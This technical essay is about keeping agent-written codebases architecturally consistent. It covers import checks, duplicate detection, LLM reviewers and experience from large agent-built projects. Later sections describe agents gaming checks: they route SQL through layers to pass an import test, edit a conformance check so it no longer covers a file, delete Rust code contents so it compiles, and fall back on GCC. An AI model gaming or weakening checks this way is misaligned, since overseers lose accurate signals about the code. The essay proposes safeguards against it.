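def imported_modules(path):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            yield node.module
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            yield from (alias.name for alias in node.names)

def test_only_repositories_import_the_database():
    for folder in ["handlers", "services"]:
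        for path in Path(folder).glob("*.py"):
            assert "database" not in imported_modules(path), (
                f"{path} imports the database. Put the query in "
                "repositories/ and call it through a service.")
```

The first function finds each file's dependencies by parsing the file into a tree of statements and picking out the imports, without running it. The test then compares those imports with the rule. In the shop's third session, the test would have failed the build at `handlers/customers.py`, even though the page worked. The error message includes the repair because the harness will add the message to the agent's context. Lopopolo says his team writes its error messages this way for the same reason.

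Developers seem more likely to fix architectural violations when those violations fail the build. Researchers checked the IBM team's code every few months, and the team removed none of the violations. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which the check ran in continuous integration, the automatic build and test of each change, and developers fixed the violations before each release.

The extraction step never finds every dependency. Ghimire and Damian also cite a benchmark in which ten checking tools found an average of 77% of the dependencies in the test code. The shop's check would miss a file that loads the database with `importlib.import_module("database")`, because the module's name appears there only as a string.

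Turning a written rule into an automatic check causes more trouble. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences with dependency rules in instruction files, but could check only 176 of them. Some of the others named parts of the system that matched no folder. Their program flagged 51 rules as broken on the day they were written, but human review confirmed only 33. In most of the other 18 cases, the check didn't match what the rule's writer meant, often because the project allowed an exception in a separate settings file.

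A new check on an old codebase may also fail the first time it runs. Thoughtworks' *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), a short note from a software consultancy, warns that first scans can turn up a large number of violations for a team to sort through. A team can get around this by listing the existing violations as exceptions and failing the build only if the list would grow. In the project that was removing the MUI library, the list would have shrunk as the team worked, and the check would have rejected any new MUI import.

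### What an import check lets through

If the shop had a check for every dependency rule in its design, those checks would flag only the customer page after six sessions. Like the reflexion model, import checks miss the second price formatter and the `is_cancelled` column. A test that `services/invoices.py` still exists would catch the merger, but somebody would have to think of writing it.

An agent can also satisfy the database check without restoring the design. Suppose the check fails in session 3 and the agent responds like this:

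```python
# repositories/orders.py
def run_query(sql, values):
    return db.execute(sql, values)

# services/orders.py
from repositories.orders import find, run_query

# handlers/customers.py
from services.orders import run_query

def customer_page(customer_id):
    rows = run_query(
        "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND status != 'cancelled'",
        [customer_id])
    return "Your orders: " + ", ".join(str(row[0]) for row in rows)
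```

Every import now goes exactly one layer down, so the build passes. But the table and column names are still in a web page, and any other page can send its own SQL through the same function. The team could add a check for SQL text under `handlers/` to stop this particular route, just as a ban on passing one service to another would have stopped some of the agents in Canedo's experiment.

### Finding duplicate functions

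Clone detectors look for repeated code. The simplest compare text, and others first replace all variable names with a placeholder, so a renamed copy still matches. Neither method would connect `currency_text`, which calls `round`, with `format_price`, which calls `quantize`.

A tool could instead run both functions on the same thousand random amounts and compare the results. In session 2, the results would all match. After the accountant's new rounding rule, the functions would differ on amounts that end in half a cent with an even digit before it, which make up one in twenty amounts with three decimal places. A detector that requires identical results would therefore stop reporting the pair just when it began to cause errors, while one that accepts 90% agreement would still report it. This method works only for functions that a tool can safely call with made-up input. It would be little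 use for `customer_page`, which needs a database of suitable orders.

False alarms limit how often a team can run any such detector on a whole codebase. A codebase with 2,000 functions has about two million pairs to compare (2,000 × 1,999 / 2), so a detector that wrongly matches one pair in 10,000 will report about 200 false duplicates. If a change adds five functions, comparing them with the existing 2,000 involves only 10,000 pairs and produces about one false report. A detector that is useless for an annual audit may therefore still be tolerable as a check on each change.

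### Comparing schemas

A schema comparison lists the differences between the database's old and new definitions. For the shop's fourth session, it would list one added column, `is_cancelled`, with a default of 0. It shows every schema change, but it can't show that `status` already records the same fact.

The report is useful mainly if a person has to approve each schema change. Lopopolo's repository contains an automatically generated description of the database schema, so an agent or reviewer can at least read all the fields in one place.

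A database can also enforce rules about its contents. This one would keep the two fields consistent:

```sql
CHECK ((status = 'cancelled') = (is_cancelled = 1))
```

With this rule, the database rejects the update when a customer presses the cancel button, so the test from session 4 fails. But anyone who knows enough to write the rule also knows that the new column is unnecessary.

### Using a model as the reviewer

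A language model can compare code directly with rules that can't be reduced to imports or columns. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate this is. The study used architectural decision records from 109 open-source projects. These are short documents in which a team states a decision and its reasons. For each decision, a similarity search retrieved five pieces of code, and four small open models then judged whether the code followed the decision, violated it, or was not enough to tell.

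Experts checked the answers on 305 decisions and found that the code did not follow 65 of them. The published percentages convert into these counts:

| Model | Violations found, of 65 | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 57 | 4 | 91.1% |
| Qwen3 | 60 | 10 | 90.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 50 | 17 | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55 | 8 | 82.9% |

These are good results for models with 8 to 15 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. But a decision also counted as not followed if the retrieved code showed no trace of it, so the project may have carried out some of the 65 in files the search didn't return. The experts judged the models' answers instead of labelling the decisions independently, which could have made them more lenient.

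Among 92 decisions that models misjudged, 42% concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as settings for Docker or Kubernetes, which is unsurprising because the models received only source code and the decision record. The most common error was misreading the logic of the decision, for example by treating partial compliance as full compliance.

False alarms become a bigger problem when violations are rare. Marco-o1's four false alarms were all on decisions that the code couldn't settle. It raised none on the 179 decisions that the code followed, but with a sample of that size, its true false-alarm rate on such decisions could still be as high as 1.7%. Ghimire and Damian found about three rule breaks per 1,000 agent-assisted commits. At that rate, a reviewer that finds 88% of violations and wrongly flags 1.7% of sound commits would flag about 20 of every 1,000 commits, of which only two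 or three would be real violations. People tend to stop reading alarms when so many are false.

Thoughtworks says some of its teams combine the two methods, using tools such as ArchUnit to check structural rules and a model to check rules about meaning. Other model runs then fix the violations. Thoughtworks recommends keeping the fixes small and verifying again, but gives no figures. It lists the technique under "Assess", its label for ideas worth exploring.

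### A controlled test on single tasks

*ContextCov* tests whether feedback from checks helps an agent while it works. A model wrote an instruction file for each of 12 Python projects, using the projects' own documentation and settings. Its system turned these files into 788 checks, of which 158 automatically test architectural rules. The rest mostly concern coding style and commands. GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 bug reports and feature requests under each of three conditions. In the first, it had only the instruction file. In the other two, it also got up to five rounds of feedback, either from the checks or from a critic model, Claude Opus 4.5.

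| Feedback | No violations, according to the checks | No violations, according to the critic | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 29.2% | 53.0% |
| Critic model | 50.3% | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Checks | 88.3% | 30.1% | 57.3% |

The checks removed every architectural violation they could detect, and the only violations left were matters of code style. Agents can evidently repair a violation once a check flags it. However, each kind of feedback did best on its own measure, and the critic gave almost the same ratings to patches made with and without the checks. It is therefore unclear how much the checks improved the code in ways they didn't measure.

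The critic's row also looks suspicious. Its two compliance figures are identical, and so are the average numbers of violations per patch behind them (1.01). One figure and its average may have been copied from the other by mistake, so the paper's claim that the critic's feedback made compliance worse than no feedback needs confirmation.

Agents solved 13 more of the 300 tasks with feedback from the checks than with no feedback (p = 0.031), so at least on these tasks, keeping to the rules did not stop them from fixing bugs. The average task took 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without.

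Every task in *ContextCov* started from the developers' own code, so violations could not build up from one task to the next. A test over many sessions would give agents the same long series of requests with and without checks. It could also run a clean-up agent after every tenth session or have all sessions share notes. In earlier experiments that covered parts of this, asking for refactoring at every checkpoint did not stop the decline in SlopCodeBench, while giving agents a list of earlier functions more than doubled their reuse in RepoReuse.

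### Two large projects written by agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described how they tried to keep a large agent-written codebase in order. Neither had a second project without these measures for comparison, and both sell the agents they used.

| | OpenAI's internal product | Anthropic's C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 1,000,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
| Duration | five months | two weeks |
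| People | three engineers, later seven | one researcher, with some help |
| Agents' work | about 1,500 merged pull requests | nearly 2,000 sessions |
| Structural checks | custom linters and tests for layers | none described |
| Clean-up | recurring agent tasks | one agent to merge duplicates, another to improve the design |
| Remaining problems | agents copy poor patterns, and long-term coherence is unknown | new features often broke old ones, and the code is well below expert standard |

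Lopopolo estimates that OpenAI's product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Besides enforcing the six layers, his team's linters limit file size and set naming rules for schemas and types. The team still had to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". Strict layers were part of the design early on, so import rules alone were probably not enough, though Lopopolo doesn't say when each linter came into use.

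The Friday clean-ups did not keep up, probably because there was too much new code to go through in a day. If the codebase grew evenly, the team added about 46,000 lines a week. Three engineers working eight hours on a Friday would each have had to go through about 1,900 lines an hour.

The team replaced the clean-ups with written principles and regular background tasks. In these tasks, agents look for code that departs from the principles, update a quality grade for each part of the product, and propose small refactorings. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these refactorings in under a minute, after which they merge automatically. Another agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code. He compares this process to garbage collection, in which a running program regularly frees memory it no longer needs.

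His main argument for frequent clean-up is that agents copy bad patterns. Suppose each one leads to another 0.1 copies per working day. Ten bad patterns that stay in the code for a five-day week become

10 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 16

while ten that an agent removes after a day have become only 11. A weekly clean-up would then have about 45% more to remove than a daily one, even if agents introduced the same number of new patterns. The rate of 0.1 is invented, and Lopopolo gives no measurement of how fast patterns spread. He also doesn't report how many duplicates or violations the background tasks find, or whether the number is falling. He writes that the team doesn't yet know how the architecture will hold together over several years.

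Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. He specified some of the compiler's design but left the details to Claude. The project cost just under $20,000 in model use. Each agent reserved a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, and if a second agent chose the same task, Git forced it to pick another. Agents also kept progress notes for later sessions. Reserving tasks keeps two agents from fixing the same bug, but they can still write the same helper while fixing different bugs.

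Carlini doesn't report how many functions were merged, so we can't tell whether the agent assigned to merge duplicates kept up with the other fifteen. Towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke existing ones. He added continuous integration with stricter rules, but still lists such breakages among the project's final limitations. They may have come from tangled structure or from the difficulty of writing compilers.

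Lattner (2026), an outside expert who has spent his career on compilers and programming languages, was more positive about the design in his review, *The Claude C Compiler*. In an extract that skybrian posted on the forum Tildes under the same title, Lattner credits the system with an ability to "preserve architectural structure" across many parts of the compiler. This is one expert's judgement of a codebase after two weeks of work. A C compiler also has a well-known conventional structure that a model could have learned in training, whereas the shop's rule about keeping invoices separate is not an established convention.

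### Where clean-up needs a decision

Clean-up agents are best suited to repairs that have only one sensible result. Merging the shop's two price formatters no longer qualifies after the seventh change, because the two now round differently. An agent that kept the older rounding would undo the accountant's request, and if it also updated the test for order 8, the test suite would still pass.

Reviewing such a change in under a minute would be risky, because the reviewer would see one formatter disappear and a few calls change, which looks like routine clean-up. Planet Argon's story of the deleted callbacks began with the same sort of tidying. It would be safer to let agents merge functions automatically only when the functions return the same results on every input the agents try, and to have the agents report the differences otherwise.

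### Who may change the rules

An agent that can edit a conformance check can make the build pass by weakening it. In the shop, one line is enough:

```python
for folder in ["handlers", "services"]:     # before
for folder in ["services"]:                 # after
```

The customer page still queries the database, but the check no longer covers that page. In the diff, the edit to the check resembles the many small test edits that accompany legitimate changes.

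At OpenAI, the agents write the linters, the build settings and many of the review comments, and they often merge their own changes. Human review is optional. Lopopolo reports no case of an agent weakening a rule, but he describes no safeguard against it. Agents have met other targets in ways their supervisors didn't intend. Some of Sumner's agents made Rust code compile by removing its contents. Carlini's agents could not produce 16-bit code small enough for Linux to start, so their compiler uses GCC, an existing compiler, for that step. Carlini calls this cheating.

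The simplest way to protect the rules from the agent is to keep them where it can't write, such as in a separate repository. If they must be in the same repository as the code, the build can run the main branch's version of the check on the agent's proposed code, so a change that edits the check is still tested against the existing version. The team can also require a named person to approve any change to the rule and check files. *ContextCov* assumes that only authorised maintainers write the instruction file, and recommends treating it as strictly as the files that control the build.

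Strict protection causes problems when rules or checks are wrong. Reviewers of 384 violations that *ContextCov* had reported in existing code found that about one in six was a false alarm. The system is designed to interpret unclear rules strictly, so "use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere in the project. An agent that meets a mistaken rule and can't change it has to stop or write worse code to satisfy it. *ContextCov* therefore suggests that the agent propose a correction to the instruction file, which works only if somebody with authority reads the proposal.

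That person needs to know why the rule exists, because an exception may be sensible, like those that architects in Buckley and colleagues' study accepted for performance reasons. An engineer who gets thirty exception requests a day from agents is likely to approve most of them unread, and the build will keep passing while the list of exceptions grows. The list is easier to control if each entry includes a reason, the approver's name, and an expiry date. When the exception for `handlers/customers.py` expires, the build fails, and somebody has to decide again whether the page may query the database.
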